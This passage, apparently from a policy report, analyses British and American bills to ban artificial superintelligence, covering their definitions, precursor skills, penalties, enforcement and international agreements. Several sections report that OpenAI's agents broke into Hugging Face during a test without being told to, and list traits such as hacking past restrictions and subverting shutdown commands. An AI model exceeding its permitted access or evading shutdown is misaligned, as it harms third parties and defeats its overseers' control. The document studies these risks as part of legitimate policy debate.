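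Supporters point out that the bills call for international action as well as a domestic ban. In the United States, Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would require the new AI department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence. It also lists cooperation with allies and export controls as ways to prevent superintelligence from being developed anywhere in the world. Sobel's bill contains a similar duty, but ministers can seek a treaty for years without getting one.

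*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) applies ControlAI's plan, which puts national bans before a treaty, to the United States. A domestic law could make an American treaty offer more credible, partly because a statute is harder to reverse than a president's promise. If the United States asked China to give up superintelligence while American companies raced to build it, Chinese officials would reasonably suspect a trick to protect America's lead.

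Critics can answer that a country that has already stopped has less to offer in return. A law could avoid this problem by taking effect only once rivals had made the same commitment. Lord Hunt told peers that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would similarly advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same. The American pause would take effect whether or not others made that commitment.

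Miotti's main reply, which Sobel and Alfour also give, is that an uncontrolled system would endanger the country that built it. This is the best answer to Castro, but it doesn't show that a national ban would keep anyone safe. If China built a superintelligence that nobody could control, Americans would be in danger whether or not their own companies had stopped. An American ban could still help by removing some of the fastest competitors and easing the pressure on the rest. But China's leaders would have to be convinced of the danger too. A government that thought it had a nine in ten chance of keeping control might take the gamble, especially if it expected its rival to.

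Miotti's reply also doesn't cover systems that fall short of superintelligence, so Castro's argument is much stronger against the pause than against the permanent ban.

Miotti thinks that countries could enforce an agreement even against a state that refused to join, because a few companies control the supply chain that Goldsmith described to the Lords. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the best chips, only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines, and the American firm Nvidia dominates chip design. The data centres use as much power as small cities, and the Federation of American Scientists has mapped the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates from free satellite images. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that some states might be reckless enough to go ahead. It argues for a ban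 with strict monitoring and enforcement, and cites the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as partial precedents.

Kaplan objects that a large data centre could just as well be mining bitcoin, processing Amazon orders or streaming films. This is a fair criticism of satellite images, but inspectors and records of chip sales could reveal much more. Other critics fear that enforcement would require widespread surveillance. Miotti himself concedes that better algorithms and chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. He sees this as a reason to act quickly, but it also means a permanent ban might get harder to enforce every year.

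### Who would decide what research is allowed

The American bill would give one department a great deal of power over AI research. Stan reports that once the pause ended, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Individuals would face prison terms, and companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

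A president could abuse these powers by leaving posts empty to prolong the pause, which would last until the department was fully staffed. An administration could also approve its friends' applications quickly and delay those of its critics. The Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic in June shows that officials can already take a company's models off the market with little explanation. The bill would add formal rules, but it would also give officials control over a company's work before the company had built anything.

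On 1 and 2 September, all G20 members endorsed the Carolina Principles, which advise against creating new regulatory bodies for AI, Forkast reported. Sanders and Casar announced their department the next day.

Lord Stevenson of Balmacara objected on more philosophical grounds, telling the Lords that "inquiry and discovery are deeply ingrained in the human psyche". He still wanted AI regulated, but asked who could do it. He doubted that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, could take on superintelligence when it was already struggling with online safety.

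Supporters reply that a few people already decide what research to do and how much danger everyone else must accept, while a government department at least answers to Congress and the courts. "We cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules," Sanders said. Lord Strasburger warned in the moratorium debate that a small group controlling superintelligence could use it to concentrate economic and political power, leaving most people "politically powerless".

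That is a good reason not to leave the decision to companies, but it doesn't show that officials would use their powers fairly, and the bill's board of independent experts would only advise the department. Most of the danger of abuse, however, comes from the charters rather than the ban, because officials reviewing applications have to judge each company's plans, which leaves them far more discretion than applying a clear prohibition would. People who fear an overpowerful regulator may therefore have less to fear from a narrow ban than from the licensing that moderates often propose. This depends on clear definitions, and some critics say the bills are so broad that they would outlaw today's models.

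### Resilience instead of prohibition

Some researchers take advanced AI seriously and still think slowing it down is the wrong priority. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. Their main example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. They want to find out how to make drug testing faster, rather than assume that superintelligence will cure nearly everything at once or that the delays are unavoidable.

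Kapoor and two colleagues think that some of the AI industry's strongest critics and its chief executives both wrongly assume a superintelligence would overcome every obstacle in society. This assumption leads the critics to concentrate on slowing the technology. The researchers expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think it would be unwise to rely on keeping them from people who would misuse them. They favour a broad set of defences and say the most neglected is resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

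Resilience work includes protecting power grids and water systems from AI failures. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) proposes a resilience agenda for American critical infrastructure. Kaplan would use benevolent AI to defend against malevolent AI, and would regulate how people use AI rather than how capable it may become. Some companies are also trying to contain AI by limiting what it can access and do, according to Axios.

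A government could do all of this and still ban superintelligence. Resilience has a serious weakness as a substitute for a ban because it works only if people are still able to recover, and supporters of a ban fear a loss of control that leaves nobody able to do so. Progress on resilience is also slow. Pendleton and colleagues warn that the use of AI in critical infrastructure is growing faster than the ability to guard against its risks, and they are writing about systems far weaker than superintelligence.

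Social obstacles may also slow AI's benefits more than its harms. For example, a company that discovers a drug can't sell it until a regulator approves it, but no approval process slowed OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face.

Kapoor and colleagues could answer that taking over a society would be a long and messy job, unlike breaking into a computer. They see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. When they asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This result is useful evidence of what agents could do in mid-2026, but it doesn't show that the gap will last. The three researchers plan to repeat the test as models improve. They also accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", so a temporary halt would fit their position better than a permanent ban.

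### Is superintelligence coming at all?

In their earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, and objected to treating it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are more scathing in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), where they call it "a scandal" that a dream from 1990s science fiction still shapes the debate. But the idea's origin in fiction is weak evidence against it, because novelists can be right about technology.

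Kaplan gives more direct reasons for doubt. He argues that self-improvement always reaches a limit, just as no programmer can make a browser fetch a page before someone asks for it. There probably is a limit, but for AI it could be far above human ability. He also argues that computers have no goals except the ones people give them. Writing the day after the Hugging Face story broke, he noted that OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test and that the system finished its assigned task. This isn't very reassuring, because nobody had told it to break into another company, and an AI system could do enormous damage while pursuing a goal that someone gave it.

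Some legislators are also sceptical. On 3 February 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Ranger told the Lords that most experts expected artificial general intelligence between 2040 and 2045, "if at all". He declared an interest as co-founder of an alliance of more than 200 small British AI businesses, then asked how such firms could win government contracts. In the same exchange, recorded in Hansard, Lord Tarassenko cited the International AI Safety Report published that day, a scientific assessment guided by 100 experts from 30 countries, which found that general-purpose AI was improving faster than anticipated.

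Progress since then has made Ranger's dates look much too late. Five days before that exchange, Tarassenko had placed general AI at the lowest of five levels on a Google DeepMind scale, roughly equal to an unskilled person. In September, Axios reported, OpenAI's president suggested that one of the company's products might already be artificial general intelligence. He had a commercial interest in saying so, and artificial general intelligence is a lower bar than superintelligence. But the AI Security Institute, which has no such interest, gave its own warning about the pace of development in November.

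Even if Ranger's estimate is right, it weakens the argument about forgone benefits. His members would lose nothing before the 2040s under a law that banned only superintelligence, because none of them could build it sooner.

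## Whether a law can define superintelligence before it exists

Drafters in London and Washington had to describe a system nobody has built, precisely enough for a court to send people to prison for building it. Both ban bills define superintelligence and then list warning signs that officials could recognise earlier. Both also restrict precursors to superintelligence, and those rules would affect AI companies long before the main prohibition did.

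### Danger in one bill, intelligence in the other

ControlAI wrote the British text with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Clause 3 defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities, which are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

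The definition doesn't mention intelligence, so a system that knew more chemistry than any professor would fall outside it if it posed no threat to the security services. A court therefore wouldn't have to decide how intelligent a machine is, which is sensible because researchers don't agree on how to measure that.

It's unclear whether the danger test would require a system to defeat all four authorities or only one. Criminals already evade the police with ordinary software, so the test's scope depends heavily on what counts as serious damage to security. A powerful hacking program might qualify even if it could do nothing else. It would also be hard to prove that a system can neutralise an army without letting it try, so a trial would probably depend on expert arguments about simulations.

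Sobel's kill-switch amendment has a narrower definition. ControlAI quotes it as covering systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system would have to be able to do all three, whereas clause 3 would also cover a system that people direct at every step.

The American bill defines a system as superintelligent if it meets either of two tests. Cappelletti, whose news agency received the bill before its release, reports that the first covers a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, and the second covers one capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second test resembles the British one but sets a much higher threshold.

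The summary that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September, almost three weeks before the bill, was broader in one respect. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That roughly describes artificial general intelligence, and OpenAI's president suggested the same day that his company might already have it. Under that wording, the permanent ban could have applied to a product already on sale.

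"Exceeds" is an improvement, but the definition may still cover general AI that falls well short of superintelligence, because it leaves open which humans a system must outperform and by how much. A system slightly better than the average office worker at most tasks exceeds human ability in one sense. Sanders and Casar could address this by adopting the Future of Life Institute's stricter definition, which requires a system to significantly outperform all humans, but their permanent ban would then apply later.

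### Did the British text change before September?

The bill Sobel introduced seems to be the draft that ControlAI had published by May. The definition Pinsent Masons quoted in September differs from the draft's clause 3 by one word, with "capability" in place of "capabilities". The prohibition Stan quotes, on "the development, deployment and operation" of these systems, repeats the draft's opening lines. Stan calls the bill the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, without the word "Security" in the draft's title.

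None of these differences would change what the law does. But an MP can introduce a bill without a finished text, so the precursor rules and penalties may have changed. The May draft needed correcting. For example, clause 20 sets the fine for an offence under clause 13(7), but the offence is in clause 13(9).

### What the British draft counts as a step towards superintelligence

ControlAI's draft divides precursors into resources, skills and "accelerants".

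A precursor resource is a measurable input that developers need, and computing power is the only one the draft requires ministers to list. The Home Secretary could designate suppliers such as data-centre operators, which would have to record who uses their computing power, how much each customer uses and, as far as the supplier knows, for what purpose. Any supplier would have to report a customer it suspected of breaking the law. The draft sets no limit on how much computing power a company may buy.

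Precursor skills are abilities that suggest an AI system is getting close to superintelligence. Ministers would have to list four of them:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful actions
- acquiring enough money to buy infrastructure, staff or other resources
- developing high-risk technology, such as biological weapons.

A skill counts only if the system can use it independently. This means that any human involvement is nominal, consists of following the system's instructions, or is otherwise too limited to give anyone meaningful control.

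Some of these descriptions are very broad, although ControlAI has called its bill "surgical". High-risk technology includes vehicles and robots "capable of causing physical harm", which covers every car. An AI system that could design a delivery van by itself might therefore have a precursor skill, if a court thought the van posed a substantial risk to public safety. Another description covers earning enough money to pay for more computing power, which many businesses would like an AI agent to do.

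An accelerant is a research goal that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or easier to build. The only accelerant ministers would have to list is automated AI research, which is described as including tasks from choosing hypotheses to designing chips.

None of these labels has any legal effect until the Home Secretary makes regulations. The draft requires the regulations but sets no deadline for the first ones, so a reluctant minister could delay the precursor rules until long after the rest of the law took effect. The draft also lets ministers add skills and accelerants later, if both Houses approve, because its drafters don't know which abilities will turn out to matter. A minister could therefore widen a very serious crime without a new Act, and Parliament could accept or reject the change but normally not amend it.

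### Intention, recklessness and life imprisonment

Clause 7 creates the main offence, which a person can commit in two ways.

The first offence is intentionally doing work designed to develop superintelligence or to "facilitate" its development. Facilitating includes any work designed to materially improve a precursor skill, and any automated AI research. A security firm that trained a model to find holes in its clients' networks could therefore commit the offence even if it had no interest in superintelligence. It couldn't defend itself by showing that it meant to do good, followed a voluntary safety code or was mainly researching something else.

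The second is recklessness. Under clause 8, prosecutors would have to show that the work carried a substantial risk of developing or facilitating superintelligence, and that the defendant ignored the risk or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same expertise would not have.

The draft makes the first of those points much easier to prove, because a court would presume a substantial risk if the work resulted in a material improvement in a precursor skill, or was even materially connected with one. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the defendant behaved unreasonably. But if a company broke the safety rules that ministers are to write under clause 13, and the breach was connected to the risk, that would establish recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary.

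A company could point to extra precautions meant to prevent superintelligence, but not to precautions for managing it once it existed. This fits ControlAI's view that nobody could control such a system, and it would give companies less reason to spend money on containment.

Under clause 13, an improvement is "material" if someone with expertise in evaluating AI would consider the system meaningfully more capable. That definition applies only to clause 13, where the penalty is a fine. Clauses 7 and 8 also use "material", for a much more serious crime, but don't define it. A judge would probably borrow clause 13's definition, but people facing prison shouldn't have to rely on that.

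An individual could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of £10 billion would be £1 billion. If the offence continued, a court could add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day, or about £1.4 million for the same company. The court would also have to confiscate the models, data and hardware involved and normally order their destruction. Clause 14 makes automated AI research a separate offence with the same penalties, so prosecutors could bring a case without mentioning superintelligence.

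Under Clause 29, the Home Secretary could also issue an emergency direction to a company that had broken no law. The power applies when a precursor skill has reached, or is approaching, a level that poses a material risk to national security. The direction could stop particular work or the use of particular systems for up to six months. Ministers could renew it only after reviewing it and giving Parliament their reasons. The power is close to the kill switch that the government rejected, except that it could also halt development.

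Part 5 of the draft would require ministers to seek a treaty that includes inspections and a way to put pressure on countries that refuse to join. Ministers would have to hold or co-host a ministerial meeting every six months and report to Parliament each year on what they had done. The first report would have to set out Britain's aims for the negotiations.

### The American text and its summary

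The American bill treats precursors more strictly. Reason, quoting the bill as introduced, reports that it defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The first is being able to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is being able to get round restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors' summary gives subverting shutdown commands as an example of a dangerous capability, so that may be another of the six.

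The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of the six traits, and deployment includes use inside the company that made it. In the earlier summary, the sponsors had proposed only that the new department monitor advanced systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, not that systems with those capabilities be banned.

The bill's separate pause depends on the computing power used to train a system, regardless of its traits. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office likens the 20-year maximum sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

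| | British draft (May 2026) | American bill (S. 5493) |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | AI that can seriously damage national security by defeating or getting round the state's authorities | AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Precursors | Four skills and automated AI research, with computing power as a monitored resource | Six traits, including hacking and the capacity to automate AI research |
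| What is forbidden | Working to improve the skills, doing so recklessly, or pursuing automated research | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one trait |
| Computing power | Suppliers keep records | Temporary pause at 10²⁵ operations and above |
| Longest prison sentence | Life | 20 years |
| Penalty for companies | Up to £18 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is greater | The "corporate death penalty" |
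| Action abroad | Duty to seek a treaty | Policy of seeking agreements and using export controls |

### A company whose AI leads a quarter of its research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision. The estimate relied on ratings by the company's own models. Both bills would apply to such a company, but in quite different ways.

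Suppose an AI developer does its research in Britain, and on Monday evening an engineer there asks a model to find a cheaper way to train its successor. Overnight the model tests 40 ideas, drops most of them, then designs and runs a second round of experiments based on the best three. On Tuesday morning the engineer reads the results and approves the best method.

Clause 6 of the British draft defines automated AI research as the objective of enabling AI to carry out AI research "to a substantial extent" with material autonomy. The draft gives no percentage, but a quarter of the research would probably count as substantial. Because the definition concerns an objective, it might also cover a company whose AI does 5% of its research if the company is trying to reach 50%.

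A model has material autonomy only if it determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person specified or approved those choices "in advance of each material stage". This model made such choices when it planned the second round, and nobody approved that round before it began. The engineer set the goal before the first round and checked the results after the second.

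The company's guilt therefore depends on whether the second round was a new "material stage", which the draft doesn't define, or a continuation of Monday's task. If it was a new stage, the company was doing automated AI research, and the people responsible could face life imprisonment under clause 7 or 14. If the engineer had approved the plan at 2am, the same experiments would not have counted as automated research.

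The rule has some rationale, since requiring a person's approval at each stage would slow the research and give someone a chance to stop it. But the person might not understand what they were approving. For precursor skills, the draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". It has no similar wording for automated research, so a company might comply by paying someone to click "approve" hundreds of times a night. A court might refuse to count that as approval, but the drafters could easily have settled the point.

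Anthropic's figure doesn't show whether its own work would satisfy clause 6. "Under human supervision" could mean that people approve each plan beforehand or that they check the results afterwards, and only the first would meet the clause's requirement.

Approving every stage wouldn't protect the company legally, either. If its next model turned out materially better at hacking, a court would presume that there had been a substantial risk, however closely people had supervised the work. Narayan told MPs that hacking abilities were growing fast, so this would probably happen with most major new models. The company would then have to rely on a court finding that it had behaved reasonably.

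Clause 38 of the British law applies only if a substantial part of the technical, computing or organisational work takes place in the United Kingdom, so it would not cover research carried out entirely in California. It could cover research planned by staff in London and run on computers abroad, so London-based Google DeepMind would be far more likely to be covered than Anthropic. This possibility also weakens Narayan's argument that Britain has too few data centres for a ban to matter.

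Having an engineer approve every experiment seems to make no difference under the American bill, because the trait the bill describes is a *capacity* to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, which the model would still have. Keeping the model inside the company wouldn't help either, since the bill covers possession and internal use. The bill also covers funding, so the company's investors might be at risk too.

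A defence lawyer could argue that leading a quarter of the research isn't the same as automating "the process". That might work, but prosecutors could instead use the other half of the phrase and argue that the model greatly accelerated research. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed would support that argument, though Reason calls it debatable whether a doubling would count as "greatly".

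A British company could therefore lower its risk considerably by changing how its staff and models work together, while an American company would have to remove the ability from its models or stop using them. The American pause would probably also prevent the company from training the successor.

### Would the American bill ban today's models?

Del Schlangen argued in Reason on 19 November that the bill would outlaw systems the leading companies already have, relying mainly on the sponsors' own words. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list of precursor traits, so the bill would cover those models if the sponsors are right about them.

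A court would judge a particular model by what it could do, not by a press release from politicians promoting a bill, who have an incentive to make AI sound capable. Even so, after the July break-in, most people reading the list would probably expect the best current models to have at least one of the six traits.

Schlangen also complains that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. Casar's planned "skinny bill" against self-improvement would need a definition. The omission matters less in the September bill, which bans the capacity to automate research, whatever it is called. The words "could lead to" are more worrying, because almost any useful ability, including reading and arithmetic, might eventually lead to superintelligence. The phrase does little harm if the six traits are the only ones that count, but the ban has no clear limit if they are examples.

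He also objects that people could go to prison for reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness is a reasonable standard when the risk is obvious, as when someone fires a gun into a crowd, but it is harsher when experts disagree about whether a model has the forbidden trait. The ban on possession makes this worse, because many people besides developers may possess a model. A university that had downloaded a freely available model with good hacking skills might be breaking the law by keeping it on a server.

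The sponsors plan for the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that they expect many existing systems to survive in a safer form. But the provisions Schlangen quotes seem to forbid possessing a system with those capabilities immediately, without allowing time to alter it. His objection is largely right about the bill as introduced. Sanders and Casar can reasonably argue that today's models are dangerous enough to restrict, but then they should say that the bill restricts them, rather than describe it mainly as a ban on superintelligence.

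### Why not wait for the finished system?

The best argument for restricting precursors follows from the British definition. A system that met it could defeat or evade the police, the intelligence services and the army. If the law applied only once such a system existed, they could no longer enforce it.

A narrower law could still apply before superintelligence exists by punishing only those who set out to build it, but prosecutors would have to prove what a company intended. Several companies now say they want to build superintelligence, and after a ban they could describe the same work as making a better assistant. Rules on precursors avoid this problem because they depend on what a company does and what its systems can do.

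Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition to Congress, paraphrases a similar argument about proof from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He argues that laws routinely cover categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. He is right that a law can work without a precise boundary. British juries decide whether driving was dangerous by comparing it with what a careful and competent driver would do. But they rely on having seen a lot of driving, and nobody has yet seen a superintelligence. That is another reason to base the offence on abilities such as hacking, which experts can test now.

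Automated AI research seems to be the riskiest precursor to delay regulating. A company can run far more copies of an AI researcher than it could hire people, and each improvement may make the copies better at finding the next one. If that happens, superintelligence could follow within months, faster than a legislature normally passes a law. Experiments also need computing power and time, which might prevent such an acceleration, but a rule written after it had begun could easily be too late.

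The model treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would also apply before superintelligence exists. Governments would halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities while people kept access to current, safe applications. The British draft is closer to this than the American bill, because it mostly punishes improving dangerous capabilities and doesn't criminalize possessing a model that already has them. Sanders and Casar could answer much of Schlangen's objection by doing the same.

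That approach also has a drawback, because useful and dangerous skills overlap. A model that gets better at writing software will usually get better at breaking into it. Clause 13 of the British draft therefore requires developers to manage abilities, possibly including ordinary programming, that carry over into a precursor skill. Ministers would have to explain to Parliament why each precaution went no further than necessary, and reconsider the explanation at least every six months. These are good safeguards, but they would limit only the precautions that ministers prescribe and would not narrow the offence in clause 7.

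Some American legislators would rather measure automated AI research than ban it. In the month after the Hugging Face break-in, the Democrat George Whitesides and the Republican Pat Harrigan introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides's office, explains that the bill would track how capable the most advanced systems are becoming at doing AI research on their own, including systems that companies haven't released. A vague definition does much less harm in a bill like this, because a company it covers has to answer questions rather than face a criminal trial. The results could also help Congress set a clear threshold for a later ban.

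The drawback is the delay. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, as reproduced on congress.wiki, would have officials suggest ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, including nationalisation, and would give them up to 360 days after it became law to recommend a permanent system of oversight. If the five-month doubling that Narayan described continued, the best models could complete hacking tasks about five times as long by the end of that period.

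## Why governments accept narrow red lines but not prohibition

Governments that refuse to ban superintelligence have already agreed to forbid several other things AI can do. Most of these rules restrict particular uses of AI, not its development. Britain has gone further by making it a crime to build one kind of AI tool. That law is especially useful for working out what ministers object to in a superintelligence ban.

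### The red lines so far

The longest list is in Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act. Since February 2025 it has banned eight practices:

- manipulating people with hidden or deceptive techniques in ways likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways likely to cause significant harm
- scoring people on their behaviour or character and then treating them badly in unrelated or disproportionate ways
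- predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from a profile of them
- scraping faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
- reading people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to guess someone's race, politics, religion or sexuality
- identifying people in public places in real time for the police, with exceptions such as searching for missing people.

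Anyone who breaks the EU AI Act's bans faces a fine of up to €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to extend the bans to AI systems that make child abuse images, or sexual images of real people without their consent.

Article 5 covers selling, supplying and using these systems. The Act exempts research and development before that stage, and everything done for military or national security purposes. A European laboratory could therefore develop software that reads workers' emotions, provided it never put the software on the market or into service. Under separate rules for the most powerful general models, the Act presumes that a model poses serious risks if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause development at about that level, while the Act requires the developer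 to assess and reduce the risks but allows development to continue.

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024, they agreed on a one-sentence red line, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They signed no treaty and arranged no inspections, so neither the United States nor China can check that the other is keeping to it.

Britain's offence concerns AI tools for producing child sexual abuse images. It forbids making, adapting, possessing or supplying anything "made or adapted" for creating such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Ministers introduced it in the Crime and Policing Bill in February 2025, and the bill became law in 2026, though it isn't clear whether this part is in force yet. A person can commit the offence without producing an image. The offence would not normally apply to a company whose ordinary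 image generator could be misused to produce one, because the company did not build the generator for that purpose.

### What the signatories of the Paris Call promised

Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is broader than these rules but has less force. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies as signatories. The next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States or China.

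The signatories agree to build a common framework for testing advanced models and managing their risks, including loss of control. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down their models, "including during training and internal use". Because this covers development as well as release, it is one of the few international commitments that would have applied to OpenAI's agents before they broke into Hugging Face.

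The Paris Call is not a red line in the sense used here, because its signatories don't declare any system or behaviour unacceptable. It sets no deadline and no level of risk at which a company must stop. Developers have to support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in line with existing arrangements. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the call was too weak.

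Britain's behaviour since then supports that criticism. The government signed a commitment to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" with independent evaluation, and within a month Reynolds rejected compulsory independent tests. He can argue that the two are consistent because the commitment lets national authorities choose which standards to set or recognise.

### The UN request and the replies

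Two weeks after the Paris Call, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a worldwide framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent oversight. Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

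Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Security Council the next day that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons. He also called for urgent negotiations on a binding agreement covering lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding each time. He asked for red lines on weapons and regulation of everything else, but did not propose prohibiting superintelligence.

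In the same debate, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that AI must always remain under human control and that the UN should be the main channel for governing technology. He also warned countries against stretching the idea of national security and putting up technological barriers, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report *中方强调应妥善使用和治理新兴科技* (2026). He was presumably thinking of American chip controls. The report doesn't mention the one-year deadline.

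In September, at the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global governance, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said he wanted a single set of global standards. Russia agreed that people must control AI but wanted each country to decide on its own controls, according to 尚 and 谭's Xinhua report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026).

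Smaller countries have gone further than the great powers. In September, the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland. They want compulsory testing before companies deploy advanced models, and suggest exploring an international institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. Even these leaders do not propose a rule that would stop companies from developing models that cross the thresholds.

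After Trump met Xi in September, Washington and Beijing also announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The White House called the latter the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", but ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that this is Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence in general, and the Chinese version refers simply to AI. Neither government has agreed to discuss a ban on systems that exceed human ability.

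### How a superintelligence ban differs

The table compares these rules with the British and American ban bills, and with the treaty on autonomous weapons that Guterres wants. The second column is based on the texts, but the other columns are partly inference, especially the judgements about cost, visibility and what would happen if other states refused.

| Rule | Does it bind use or development? | Does the thing exist? | Who at home bears the cost? | Can anyone see a breach? | Does it work if other states refuse? |
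|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU's banned practices | Sale, supply and use | Mostly yes | Police forces and some software sellers | Often, because the people affected can complain | Yes, within the EU |
| US–Chinese nuclear statement | Use | No public evidence that it does | Almost nobody | No | Partly, because a country still reduces its own risk of accidents |
| British offence on child abuse image tools | Making, possession and supply | Yes | Offenders | Sometimes, when police search a device | Partly, because people abroad can still make the tools |
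| Paris Call | Both, through testing, reporting and shutdown mechanisms | Yes | AI companies, lightly | Mostly only if companies report it | Partly |
| Autonomous weapons treaty (not agreed) | Mainly use, depending on the text | Yes, in some forms | Armed forces and arms makers | Rarely | Poorly, because a rival could gain an advantage |
| Superintelligence ban (not adopted) | Development as well as use | No | Leading AI companies, their investors and customers | Perhaps for huge training runs, rarely for research inside a company | Hardly, because one system built abroad could be enough |

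Even a narrow rule can fail if it takes away something that powerful states want. A treaty on autonomous weapons would cover a specific use of AI that people already fear, and companies could go on developing general models. Yet a push by about 100 countries to start negotiating one fell short in Geneva in November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

### A ban on making a tool

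The British government that turned down Sobel's bill also asked Parliament to make it a crime to build or even possess one kind of AI tool, and Parliament did so. This rules out the simplest explanation for ministers' reluctance, that they will regulate how people use AI but not what people build.

Britain's ban on tools for producing child abuse images also weakens ministers' objection to the kill switch, which is that a British rule does little while other countries have none. The government banned these tools even though people abroad can still make them and someone in Britain can download them.

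The difference is probably in how the harm happens. Each time British police remove an abuse tool, they may prevent some abuse, even if thousands of tools remain elsewhere. But if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could endanger everyone, as campaigners fear, a ban in only one country would prevent much less harm. So ministers can consistently support a national ban on abuse tools and doubt the value of a national ban on superintelligence. This reasoning supports an international ban on superintelligence, though, and the British government hasn't proposed that either.

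Three other features made the British offence easy to accept. Courts already knew what a child abuse image was, because producing one was a crime long before AI could do it. No respectable company sells AI tools for making these images. And Britain gives up no economic or military advantage by banning them, whatever other countries do. This case alone therefore can't show whether governments accept narrow bans because the banned thing is easy to define, because industry has little to lose, or because rivals gain no advantage.

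### Unclear definitions

EU legislators evidently accepted a good deal of uncertainty when they wanted a rule, so vagueness is probably not the main obstacle to prohibition. European courts applying Article 5 of the EU AI Act may have to decide whether a technique is "purposefully manipulative" and whether the harm is "significant". The European Commission published well over 100 pages of guidelines to explain the article's list of prohibited practices.

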